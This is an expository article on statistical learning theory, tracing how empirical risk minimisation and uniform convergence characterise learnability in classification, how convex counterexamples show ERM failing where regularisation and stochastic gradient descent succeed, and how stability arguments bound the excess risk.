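# Learnability beyond empirical risk minimisation: stable learning rules and what they characterise

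## Learning problems, empirical risk minimisation and uniform convergence

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from random examples. It concerns how well a procedure trained on a finite sample will do on fresh data from the same source, and how large the sample has to be. Vladimir Vapnik, one of its founders, recalls in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) that the theory began in the late 1960s and stayed purely theoretical until the 1990s. Its most basic question is which problems are learnable, meaning that some procedure comes arbitrarily close to the best possible answer as the sample grows. This definition ignores running time, so a problem counts as learnable even if the only procedure that learns it is too slow to run.

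Empirical risk minimisation picks, from a given class of hypotheses, one that fits the sample best. For decades, the accepted view was that this rule would learn any learnable problem. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) refuted this with a convex problem that other rules learn and empirical risk minimisation does not, and they characterised learnability by the stability of learning rules instead. The older theory remains correct for the problems it was developed from, especially classification, and the newer theory uses its definitions.

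### The General Learning Setting

Vapnik's General Learning Setting covers most statistical learning problems. A learning problem in it consists of a hypothesis class H, an instance space Z and a loss function f, where f(h; z) measures how badly hypothesis h does on instance z. The loss is bounded, so |f(h; z)| never exceeds some constant B. The learner knows H, Z and f, but not the probability distribution D on Z from which instances are drawn. It receives only a sample S = (z₁, …, z_m) of m independent draws from D. A learning rule A maps each such sample S to a hypothesis A(S).

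Three problems of this form:

- In binary classification an instance is a pair (x, y) of an object and a label, 0 or 1. A hypothesis is a function from objects to labels, and the loss is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise.
- In k-means clustering an instance is a point in space, without a label, and a hypothesis is a set of k points, the centroids. The loss is the squared distance from z to the nearest centroid. (It stays bounded if all the points lie in a bounded region.)
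- In stochastic convex optimisation H is a closed, bounded, convex set of vectors, possibly in infinitely many dimensions. For each z the loss is a convex function of h, and it is Lipschitz: between two hypotheses it changes by at most a fixed multiple of their distance. A simple case is to find the point h with the smallest average distance ‖h − z‖ to a random point z.

Regression and density estimation fit as well. A setting this broad has very little structure. As Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) note in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, only the loss connects hypotheses with data, a hypothesis need not be a function, and an instance need not split into an input and an output. Proofs that reduce a problem to classification may therefore not apply.

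The risk F(h) of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a fresh instance, the empirical risk F_S(h) is its average loss on the sample, and F* is the lowest risk attainable in H:

F(h) = E_{z∼D}[ f(h; z) ]

F_S(h) = (1/m) · ( f(h; z₁) + … + f(h; z_m) )

F* = inf_{h∈H} F(h)

In binary classification, F(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a new example. The goal is to find an h with small F(h), but the learner can compute only F_S(h).

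### One rate for every distribution

A problem is learnable if there are a rule A and a rate ε(m), falling to zero as m grows, such that for every distribution D

E_{S∼D^m}[ F(A(S)) − F* ] ≤ ε(m).

A rule with this property is universally consistent. The definition is strong mainly because the rate must hold for all distributions at once. This lets someone with ten thousand examples tell in advance how good the result will be, on average over samples, without knowing anything about D.

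Allowing each distribution its own rate would be a much weaker requirement, as the following example shows. Let the objects be the natural numbers, let H contain every function from the numbers to {0, 1}, and suppose that one of these functions gives the true labels. Consider the rule that memorises the label of each number in the sample and answers 0 for all other numbers. Under any fixed distribution, the total probability of the unseen numbers tends to zero as the sample grows, so the risk of this rule does too. But for any sample size m, D can be uniform over a million times m numbers, half of them labelled 1, and then the rule is wrong on nearly half of all fresh examples. No single rate therefore covers all these distributions. No other rule has such a rate either, because the labels in the sample carry no information about the labels outside it.

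The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. Villa and colleagues state it for any domain that supports a continuous distribution and any class rich enough to come arbitrarily close to the best classifier under every distribution. For each algorithm and sample size, there is then a distribution on which the expected risk exceeds the optimum by more than 1/4. So only restricted classes can be learnable, and the question is which restrictions are enough.

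Many texts define learnability in terms of probabilities. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It requires that for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ there is a sample size such that, with at least that many examples, the learner's risk is within ε of the best risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the loss is bounded, the same problems are learnable under both definitions.

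Basic PAC learning assumes the realisable case, in which some hypothesis in H has zero risk. The agnostic case drops this assumption, so F* may be large, and the learner only has to achieve risk close to F*.

A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return an element of a larger set on which the loss is still defined. An improper learner's risk is still compared with F*, the best risk within H. Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, includes both sets in the framework. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a learning rule as a map into H, so their theory covers proper learners. The distinction does not affect which classes are learnable in binary classification, but it can in other learning problems.

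### Fitting the sample and generalising from it

An empirical risk minimiser, or ERM, is a rule that always returns a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk:

F_S(A(S)) = inf_{h∈H} F_S(h).

Several hypotheses may tie for the minimum, so a problem can have many ERMs, and some of them may learn while others do not.

An asymptotic empirical risk minimiser, or AERM, is a rule whose expected empirical risk may exceed the minimum by an amount ε_erm(m) that tends to zero as the sample size m grows. For example, a rule that sets aside the last √m examples and minimises the empirical risk on the others is an AERM but in general not an ERM. The examples set aside make up only a fraction 1/√m of the sample, so the excess is at most 2B/√m.

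A rule generalises if the empirical risk of the hypothesis it returns is a fair estimate of that hypothesis's true risk, that is, if

E_{S∼D^m}[ |F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))| ] ≤ ε_gen(m)

for some rate ε_gen(m) that tends to zero. It is easy to confuse this with consistency. A rule that ignores the data and returns the same hypothesis every time generalises very well, because the average loss of one fixed hypothesis converges to its expectation. Unless that hypothesis happens to be the best one, the rule learns nothing. The memorising rule on the natural numbers fails in the opposite way: it fits every sample perfectly, which makes it an ERM, while its true risk can be close to one half. Some authors, Vapnik among them, build a form of generalisation into the word "consistent", so definitions need checking when one moves between texts.

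### Why uniform convergence makes every ERM succeed

By the law of large numbers, F_S(h) approaches F(h) for any hypothesis chosen before the data arrive. An ERM chooses its hypothesis afterwards, and it chooses the one that looks best. If H is large, some hypothesis may look good by luck, and the ERM will tend to find it. A guarantee therefore has to cover all hypotheses simultaneously. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studied this kind of convergence for classes of events. For a learning problem, uniform convergence means that

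sup_D E_{S∼D^m}[ sup_{h∈H} |F(h) − F_S(h)| ] → 0 as m → ∞.

The inner supremum takes the hypothesis whose empirical risk is furthest off, the outer one the least favourable distribution.

Suppose now that on some sample the two risks differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H. Let ĥ be the output of an ERM and h any competitor. Then

F(ĥ) ≤ F_S(ĥ) + ε/2

≤ F_S(h) + ε/2

≤ F(h) + ε.

The first and third steps hold because the empirical and population risks are close, and the second holds because ĥ minimises F_S. Since h was arbitrary, the population risk of ĥ is within ε of F*, however the ERM breaks ties. The same argument works for an AERM if its excess empirical risk is added in the second step.

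Finite classes always have uniform convergence. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts the probability that a single hypothesis is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2mε²). Adding this up over the class gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2mε²) for the probability that any hypothesis is off, and this is at most δ once

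m ≥ log(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 2,442 examples for a thousand hypotheses and 3,823 for a million. The number of examples depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which suggests that counting hypotheses is too crude a measure for infinite classes.

### Binary classification and the VC dimension

The better measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class H shatters a finite set of objects if its members produce every assignment of 0s and 1s to those objects. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

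The threshold functions on the real line, h_a(x) = 1 if x < a and 0 otherwise, form an infinite class with VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, but for two points c₁ < c₂, no threshold gives label 0 to c₁ and label 1 to c₂. Intervals have VC dimension 2, since they can label two points in every way but cannot produce 1, 0, 1 on three points in order. Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4. The dimension equals the number of parameters in these three cases, but not in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class of sine-based functions with a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

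For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. Uniform convergence holds.
3. Every ERM learns the problem.
4. The problem is learnable by some rule.

The proof that 1 implies 2 uses a counting lemma due independently to Sauer, Shelah and Perles. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d different labellings of m points once m > d + 1. This bound is polynomial in m, whereas there are 2^m possible labellings. Intervals produce only 5,051 labellings of a hundred points, out of about 10³⁰. The class therefore behaves like a small finite class on any finite sample, and with some additional work the argument for finite classes extends to it. The three-line proof above shows that 2 implies 3, and 3 immediately implies 4.

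The remaining step, from 4 back to 1, is the surprising one because it rules out every learning rule, not only ERMs. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for each m, H shatters some set of 2m objects. Under the uniform distribution on that set, a sample of m examples leaves at least half of the objects unseen, and every labelling of the unseen objects agrees with some hypothesis in H. So for any learning rule, there is a labelling from H for which the rule's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof depends on the 0–1 loss and on the freedom to label objects arbitrarily, and neither is available in the General Learning Setting.

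The VC dimension d also determines how much data is needed. In the agnostic case, the necessary sample size is (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors. In the realisable case, the denominator is ε instead of ε², with an extra logarithmic factor in the upper bound.

Regression has a similar theory, in which hypotheses return real numbers and the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. A class shatters the points x₁, …, x_d at scale γ if there are reference values r₁, …, r_d such that, however one divides the points into two groups, some hypothesis lies at least γ above the reference values on one group and at least γ below them on the other. The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class shatters at that scale. Bounded regression with the squared or the absolute loss is learnable exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0, and uniform convergence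 holds under the same condition. When Villa and colleagues wrote their survey, it was still open whether the equivalence extends to other losses.

### Vapnik's extension to general problems

The equivalence gave the field a test for learnability and a method that works whenever any method does. Vapnik tried to show that uniform convergence is also necessary for general problems, at least when the learner is an ERM. Vapnik (1999) describes an immediate obstacle to this in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*.

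Start from any problem on which ERM fails, with a class H as wild as one likes. Add one hypothesis h̃ that beats all the others on every instance:

f(h̃; z) < inf_{h∈H} f(h; z) for all z in Z.

Suppose uniform convergence fails for a hypothesis class, and we add a hypothesis h̃ whose loss on every example is lower than that of any other hypothesis. Then h̃ has the lowest empirical risk on every sample and the lowest risk under every distribution, so any ERM finds the best hypothesis after a single example. The enlarged problem is therefore learnable by ERM, but uniform convergence still fails because the original hypotheses remain in the class. This cannot happen in binary classification, because a classifier that is right about (x, 1) is wrong about (x, 0), where its loss is 1, the largest possible.

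Vapnik regarded these cases as trivial and changed the definition of consistency to exclude them. He wanted conditions that depend on the capacity of the class as a whole, without any need to check whether it contains one special member. ERM is strictly consistent (he also writes "nontrivially consistent") under a distribution D if for every real number c

inf_{h: F(h)≥c} F_S(h) → inf_{h: F(h)≥c} F(h)

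in probability as m grows, wherever some hypotheses remain. One discards all hypotheses with risk below c and requires the lowest empirical risk among the remaining ones to converge to their lowest true risk. With c just above the risk of h̃, the dominating hypothesis drops out, and the wild class has to pass the test on its own.

His Key Theorem, which he credits to joint work with Chervonenkis from 1989, is that ERM is strictly consistent if and only if one-sided uniform convergence holds:

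sup_{h∈H} ( F(h) − F_S(h) ) → 0 in probability.

One-sided means that only hypotheses whose empirical risk is below their true risk count against the class. The equivalence holds for each distribution separately.

To sketch the proof, suppose first that one-sided convergence holds. Then no hypothesis can have an empirical risk much below its true risk, so among hypotheses with true risk at least c, the lowest empirical risk cannot fall far below the lowest true risk. It cannot be far above it either, by the law of large numbers applied to a single near-best member of this group. Conversely, suppose one-sided convergence fails. Then for some ε, and for arbitrarily large samples, there is a non-vanishing probability that some hypothesis has F(h) − F_S(h) > ε. If we divide the range of possible risks into finitely many bands of width ε/2, at least one band must contain such a hypothesis with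 non-vanishing probability for arbitrarily large samples. Let c be the lower end of that band. The hypothesis has empirical risk below c − ε/2, while the lowest true risk among hypotheses with F(h) ≥ c is at least c, so strict consistency fails at c.

Vapnik concluded from the theorem that any analysis of ERM must be a worst-case analysis, since the worst hypothesis in the class determines whether ERM is consistent. This is true of strict consistency, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later argued that it is more than ordinary learning requires. Suppose the best hypothesis has risk 0.1 and an empirical risk close to that, but in every sample, however large, some hypothesis of risk 0.5 happens to have an empirical risk of 0.3. Uniform convergence fails, and so does strict consistency at c = 0.5. Yet an ERM never returns a hypothesis of this kind, because the best hypothesis still has a lower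 empirical risk. The example doesn't need a hypothesis with the lowest loss on every instance, so strict consistency can exclude nontrivial problems as well.

The theorem also covers only ERM, which was partly a choice of subject. Vapnik recounts that seminars at the Moscow Institute of Control Science, from 1963 on, considered two general principles of learning, ERM and stochastic approximation. Stochastic approximation adjusts the hypothesis by a gradient step after each example. He judged it too wasteful, because it uses each example only once, and thought that with repeated passes over the data it became either a way of minimising the empirical risk or a form of regularisation. In his words, "the key problem became that of exploring the ERM principle". Vapnik's 2020 lecture slides, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, still give the classical criterion, finite VC dimension, as the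 necessary and sufficient condition for minimising risk from data in problems of predicting y from x.

Learnability and learnability by ERM had been proved equivalent for classification and regression. Nobody had proved that the first implies the second for general problems, but the Key Theorem seemed to extend the equivalence to all but artificial cases, and ERM learned even in those. It was natural to conclude that an ERM can learn any learnable problem and that there was no need to look for other kinds of rules.

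## A convex problem that every empirical risk minimiser fails to learn

How much a counterexample to the older view proves depends on how badly empirical risk minimisation fails, and there are four cases, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Some ERM fails.** Good and bad hypotheses tie for the lowest empirical risk, and only some ways of breaking the ties lead to learning.
- **Every exact ERM fails.** This happens, for example, if the minimiser is unique and bad. A hypothesis with slightly higher empirical risk may still be good.
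- **Every near-minimiser fails.** All hypotheses whose empirical risk lies within some stated distance of the minimum are bad.
- **Every proper rule fails.** The problem is then not learnable in the sense of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

The interesting examples are learnable problems on which ERM fails as badly as possible. Binary classification with infinite VC dimension isn't evidence against ERM in particular, because every proper rule fails there. Some multiclass problems, discussed later, have both successful and failing ERMs.

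### Missing coordinates

The example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is about finding the centre of a distribution from incomplete data. The hypothesis class H is the unit ball in d dimensions, that is, all vectors h with ‖h‖ ≤ 1. An instance is a pair (x, a), where x is a point in the ball and a is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one confidence value for each coordinate of x. The loss is

f(h; x, a) = ‖a * (h − x)‖ = √( Σᵢ a[i]² (h[i] − x[i])² ),

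where * multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If a[i] = 0, coordinate i of x is missing and has no effect on the loss. The loss is convex in h. It is also 1-Lipschitz, because multiplying by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot increase a distance. This makes it a stochastic convex optimisation problem, and both regularisation and stochastic gradient descent learn all of those, as the next section explains.

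Now let x always be 0, and let a fair coin decide for each coordinate separately whether a[i] is 0 or 1. The best hypothesis is the origin, with risk 0. Suppose the learner has m = 10 examples in d = 1024 dimensions. Any given coordinate is missing from all ten with probability 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024. The coordinates are independent, so the probability that at least one of them is missing from the whole sample is

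1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.63.

Suppose this happens for coordinate j, and let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The loss of e_j on each example is a[j], which is 0 throughout the sample, so e_j has empirical risk 0. Since the loss is never negative, e_j is an empirical risk minimiser. On a fresh instance a[j] is 1 with probability 1/2, so the true risk of e_j is 1/2. If several coordinates are missing, a unit vector spread over them has a higher true risk, up to about 0.71.

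The same calculation works for every sample size m if d = 2^m. In infinitely many dimensions, where H is the unit ball of a Hilbert space, a single distribution covers all sample sizes, because any finite sample misses some coordinate with probability 1. Uniform convergence also fails, since the empirical and true risks of e_j always differ by 1/2.

So far this shows only that some ERM fails. The origin also has empirical risk 0, and an ERM that returned it would be right. Breaking ties by flatness, a popular rule that chooses a minimiser around which the empirical risk stays low, does not always prevent the failure. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, give a smooth convex problem that, with constant probability, has a minimiser with zero empirical risk throughout a ball around it but true risk bounded away from zero, while a sharp minimiser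 of the same problem generalises optimally. They also show that two algorithms designed to find flat regions can end at hypotheses with constant risk.

### A unique minimiser that is bad

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the ties altogether. They work in infinitely many dimensions and add a small term to the loss:

f(h; x, a) = ‖a * (h − x)‖ + 0.01 · Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ (h[i] − 1)².

The new term adds a small penalty for each coordinate of h that differs from 1, with a weight that halves from one coordinate to the next. The loss remains convex, and its Lipschitz constant is slightly above 1. The distribution is the same as before, with x = 0 and a drawn by fair coin flips.

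1. *The minimiser is unique.* Every coordinate has a positive weight in the new term, so the term is strictly convex in h, and so is the empirical risk. A strictly convex function can't have two minimisers on a convex set, because it would be lower still at their midpoint.
2. *The minimiser lies on the boundary of the ball.* With probability 1 some coordinate j is missing from the whole sample. The empirical risk then depends on h[j] only through 0.01 · 2⁻ʲ (h[j] − 1)², which falls as h[j] rises towards 1. If the minimiser ĥ were strictly inside the ball, ĥ[j] would be below 1, and one could increase it a little without leaving the ball. That would lower the empirical risk, which is impossible. Hence ‖ĥ‖ = 1.
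3. *Its risk is at least 1/2.* The added term is never negative, so we can drop it. For numbers t between 0 and 1 we have √t ≥ t, and each a[i] equals 1 with probability 1/2. Therefore

   F(ĥ) ≥ E √( Σᵢ a[i] ĥ[i]² ) ≥ E Σᵢ a[i] ĥ[i]² = ½ ‖ĥ‖² = ½.

4. *The best risk is at most 0.01.* At the origin the first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.01 · (½ + ¼ + …) = 0.01.

So for every sample size, the risk of the only ERM exceeds the best risk by at least 0.49, but other rules can still learn the problem. This refutes the older view without using the kind of example Vapnik wanted to exclude, in which one hypothesis dominates all the others.

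However, the failure depends on a minute difference in empirical risk between the minimiser ĥ and the origin, which is almost optimal. With ten examples, moving a distance t along coordinates that occur in the sample raises the first term by at least t/10 on average and lowers the second by less than 0.012·t, so ĥ is zero on all of those coordinates. Its whole advantage over the origin comes from the missing coordinates. If the first of these is number j, the advantage is at most 0.02 · 2⁻ʲ, and j is 1,024 on average. The advantage is usually below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far too small for any ordinary numerical method to detect.

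This matters because practical methods don't minimise the empirical risk exactly. The optimisation literature calls ERM "sample average approximation", and *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, a survey by Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), emphasises the distinction between statistical accuracy (how well the sample represents the distribution) and optimisation accuracy (how closely a method minimises the empirical risk). An example in which a good hypothesis has empirical risk 10⁻¹⁰⁰ above the minimum refutes exact ERM, but we can't conclude much from it about approximate ERM.

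### How many dimensions the failure needs

In any fixed finite dimension d, Lipschitz losses on a ball have uniform convergence, so every ERM succeeds given enough examples. To prove this, one covers the ball with finitely many small cells and applies the argument for finite classes. About d/ε² examples are enough for accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors. A counterexample in finite dimension therefore needs a d that grows with m.

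In the missing-coordinates problem, d has to be about 2^m for m examples, so the problem proves only that ERM may need about log d examples. In 1,024 dimensions, going from ten examples to twenty reduces the probability of a missing coordinate from 0.63 to 0.001. There was a large gap between this lower bound of log d and the upper bound of d/ε².

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed most of it. He kept the idea of a direction that never shows up in the sample, but gave up the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has exponentially many that are at least 60 degrees apart. Specifically, there is a set W of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors such that any two of them have inner product at most 1/2. Each instance is a random subset V of W, which contains each vector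 with probability 1/2, and the loss is

f(h; V) = max{ 1/2, max_{w∈V} ⟨w, h⟩ }.

The loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it is 1-Lipschitz. At h = w, for any w in W, the loss is 1 if w belongs to V and 1/2 otherwise, so the risk of w is 3/4. The origin has risk 1/2, the lowest possible. The probability that a particular w is absent from all m subsets in the sample is 2^(−m), and there are at least 2^(d/6) candidates. So if m ≤ d/6, then with probability above 1/2 some w never appears. This w has empirical risk 1/2, so it is an empirical risk minimiser, but its true risk exceeds the minimum by 1/4. With ten examples, 60 dimensions are enough for this failure, whereas the missing-coordinates problem needed 1,024.

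ERM can still fail when the losses are smooth or easy to compute. Feldman gives a smooth version, with an excess risk of 1/128, and a version that uses error-correcting codes and has a loss computable in time proportional to d. Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates doesn't prevent the failure either. If the convex losses must lie between 0 and 1 but need not be Lipschitz, ERM can fail at every sample size in a two-dimensional disc, although other methods learn such problems.

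Feldman's result is weaker than the one from 2010 in that it shows only that some ERM fails, since the origin is again an ERM, and a good one. He noted that his construction seemed much harder to modify to make the minimiser unique, and he left open whether a unique bad minimiser can occur when d is only proportional to m.

### Sample sizes for uniform convergence, for ERM and for the best rule

Feldman also asked how the required sample size depends on the accuracy ε. He proved that uniform convergence needs at least on the order of d/ε² examples, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For ERM he could prove a lower bound of only order d/ε, so ERM might need fewer examples than uniform convergence, even if it breaks every tie in the worst way.

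Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, for every ERM and for every hypothesis within ε of the lowest empirical risk. They explain the improvement by comparing two problems about coin tosses. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one with probability ½ − ε, but only about 1/ε to distinguish probability ε from 2ε, because the result of a single toss varies much less when heads are rare.

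To find the coin in a convex problem, let h* be the best hypothesis and draw the tangent to each loss at h*. By convexity the loss lies above its tangent everywhere, so the gap between them at another hypothesis h is never negative. If h* is in the interior of the ball, the tangents average out to a flat one, and the expected gap at h is exactly the excess risk F(h) − F*. A bad hypothesis is one with an expected gap of at least 2ε, and because the gaps are non-negative and bounded, the probability that their average on the sample falls below ε is at most exp(−cεm) for some constant c. A grid of roughly (1/ε)^d points represents the whole ball, and adding up the probabilities over the grid gives the term d/ε. The tangents themselves still fluctuate with the sample. But their average slope is off by only about 1/√m whatever the dimension, and this gives the term 1/ε². (The proof needs an extra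 step when h* is on the boundary.)

With m samples, the worst ERM therefore has excess risk of order d/m + 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, collect the results for 1-Lipschitz convex losses on a Euclidean ball. The table gives the orders of magnitude for radius 1 and failure probability δ. Its last column evaluates them for a million dimensions, ε = 0.01 and a fixed δ, without constants or logarithmic factors.

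| What has to succeed | Examples needed | d = 10⁶, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible rule | log(1/δ)/ε² | 10⁴ |
| Every ERM | d/ε + log(1/δ)/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Uniform convergence | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 10¹⁰ |

(For uniform convergence, Cheng and colleagues first subtract from each loss its value at the origin. Without this, adding large random constants to the losses would make uniform convergence impossible while leaving the optimisation problem unchanged. The bound on the loss in the General Learning Setting has a similar effect.)

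In binary classification these three sample sizes are nearly the same. Here the first doesn't depend on the dimension d, but the other two go to infinity as d does.

Convexity is essential to the separation. Cheng and colleagues show that if the losses on the ball need only be Lipschitz, all three sample sizes are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Their lower bound uses a small tent-shaped bump around each of exponentially many well-separated points, where one bump appears with a slightly different frequency from the rest. Any proper rule has to find that point to do well, and as d grows every proper rule fails. Convexity therefore makes learning possible without dependence on the dimension, though ERM does not get the full benefit of it. The shape of the domain also matters. On a cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, every proper rule needs a sample proportional to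 d even for linear losses, and ERM does as well as any other rule.

### When all near-minimisers are bad

The ERM row of the table describes the worst ERM. Burla and Livni (2026) show in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that even the best ERM can fail, which resolves Feldman's open question. For every sample size m, they construct a convex, 1-Lipschitz problem in d = 6m dimensions and a distribution such that, with probability at least 1/2 over the sample, every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. The exact minimiser is also unique. This margin shrinks only polynomially with the sample size, whereas in the 2010 example a good hypothesis was exponentially close to the minimum.

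Burla and Livni explain why Feldman's problem can't be repaired by adding a random linear term to each loss so that the origin stops being a minimiser. Linear losses on the ball converge uniformly, so the average of the random terms stays close to its mean, but the repair would need that average to point to a different hypothesis for every sample.

Their solution splits h into two parts, a message and a code. A linear term in the loss drives the message part towards a vector that records which instances are in the sample. Each possible sample has a codeword. Moving the code part in the codeword's direction does not increase Feldman's loss on that sample, but does increase it on at least half of all fresh instances. A further convex term lowers the loss when the code part moves towards the codeword for the sample recorded in the message part. Minimising the empirical risk therefore leads to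 a hypothesis that overfits that particular sample. In a simplified version with about m² dimensions, where the sample is unlikely to contain repeats, the minimiser has a closed form, in which the message part is the record scaled to length 1/2 and the code part is half the codeword.

The result is about rates, and the constants in the proof are very small. Its lower bound on the excess risk is below 0.0001, compared with 1/4 in Feldman's example. The accuracy cannot be relaxed to order m^(−1/2), because regularisation learns every convex problem with a hypothesis that close to the lowest empirical risk. It is not known whether all near-minimisers can fail at accuracies between m^(−3/2) and m^(−1/2).

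Because the theorem covers approximate minimisers, it applies to gradient descent on the empirical risk. This algorithm starts at the origin and takes T downhill steps of size η, returning to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. The average of its iterates comes within about η + 1/(ηT) of the lowest empirical risk, so a long run with small steps produces a near-minimiser. Burla and Livni conclude that once ηT reaches order m^(3/2), there is a convex problem on which gradient descent has constant excess risk. For shorter runs, with ηT above √m, they prove a lower bound of order √(ηT/m^(3/2)). At ηT = √m this bound equals 1/√m, the best rate that any rule can achieve, and it rises as ηT grows. Gradient descent achieves the 1/√m rate on every convex problem with T = m² steps of size m^(−3/2). Earlier work had shown this kind of overfitting only for runs exponentially long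 in m. The best known upper bound, of order η√T + ηT/m, is still higher than the lower bounds, so the exact excess risk from training too long remains unknown.

Burla and Livni were interested in the conjecture that, for large neural networks, a typical solution that fits the training data generalises, however one finds it. Their theorem gives one convex problem on which all near-minimisers fail. They raise the objection that this result covers typical minimisers but not typical problems, since ERM may do well on many other convex problems. They reply that stochastic gradient descent and regularised ERM learn every convex problem, including this one, so the success of these methods can't be explained by a general property of hypotheses that fit the sample.

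## How regularisation and stochastic gradient descent learn the same problem

Empirical risk minimisation fails on the missing-coordinates problem because moving along a coordinate missing from the sample does not increase the empirical risk. Two standard methods avoid this failure. Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of h to the empirical risk and minimises the sum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) goes through the sample once and takes a small step after each example. Both learn every stochastic convex optimisation problem, in any number of dimensions, with an excess risk of order 1/√m.

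In this section, L is the Lipschitz constant of the losses, and H is the ball of all vectors with norm at most B. (Earlier, B was the bound on the loss.)

### Strong convexity keeps the minimiser in place

A function g on H is λ-strongly convex, for some λ > 0, if g(h) − (λ/2)‖h‖² is still convex. It then curves upwards at least as much as a parabola, and if ĥ minimises g over H, every other h in H satisfies

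g(h) − g(ĥ) ≥ (λ/2) ‖h − ĥ‖².

A hypothesis that nearly minimises g must therefore lie close to ĥ. An ordinary convex function can be nearly flat over a long distance, so its near-minimisers can be far apart.

Suppose for now that every loss is λ-strongly convex in h. Let ĥ be the ERM on a sample S. Let S′ be S with the example zᵢ replaced by another instance zᵢ′, and let ĥ′ be the ERM on S′. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound the distance between ĥ and ĥ′ in three steps.

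1. *The new minimiser is nearly as good on the old sample.* Since ĥ′ minimises the empirical risk on S′, it does at least as well there as ĥ. The two samples differ in one example, so passing from S′ to S changes the comparison by two terms, one for zᵢ and one for zᵢ′, and each is at most (L/m)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖. Hence F_S(ĥ′) − F_S(ĥ) ≤ (2L/m)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖.
2. *Strong convexity gives a lower bound.* The same difference is at least (λ/2)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖².
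3. *The two bounds together limit the distance.* They give ‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖ ≤ 4L/(λm). Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, for every instance z

   |f(ĥ′; z) − f(ĥ; z)| ≤ 4L²/(λm).

Neither the dimension nor any other measure of the size of H appears in the bound. Burla and Livni trace this use of strong convexity to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff.

To get from here to the risk, let zᵢ′ be a fresh draw from D. It played no part in choosing ĥ, so the expected loss of ĥ on zᵢ′ is the expected risk of ĥ. And zᵢ′ is to ĥ′ exactly what zᵢ is to ĥ, so the expected loss of ĥ′ on zᵢ′ equals the expected loss of ĥ on zᵢ. The two losses on zᵢ′ differ by at most 4L²/(λm). Averaging over i shows that the risk of ĥ exceeds its empirical risk by at most this much in expectation. The lowest empirical risk is on average no higher than F*, since any fixed h has expected empirical risk F(h). Therefore

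E[ F(ĥ) − F* ] ≤ 4L²/(λm).

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so the excess risk is at most 4L²/(δλm) with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The penalised problem

Many convex losses are not strongly convex (linear ones, for example). Regularised ERM supplies the missing curvature by minimising

F_S(h) + (λ/2) ‖h‖².

This is the same as ERM with the modified loss f(h; z) + (λ/2)‖h‖², which is λ-strongly convex and (L + λB)-Lipschitz, so the bound above applies to it. The modified problem may have a different best hypothesis, but since the penalty never exceeds λB²/2, the difference costs at most that much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised minimiser ĥ_λ satisfies

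F(ĥ_λ) − F* ≤ λB²/2 + 4(L + λB)²/(δλm).

A large λ makes the first term large and a small λ the second. The choice λ = 4L/(B√(δm)) balances them and gives

F(ĥ_λ) − F* ≤ (4LB/√(δm)) · (1 + 8/(δm)).

For L = B = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, λ is about 0.126 and the excess risk is at most about 0.13, whatever the dimension. Without Markov's inequality, the same argument bounds the average excess risk over samples by about 0.03 when λ is 0.04. The dependence on δ is poor, since lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many examples to guarantee the same accuracy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that a logarithmic dependence was possible.

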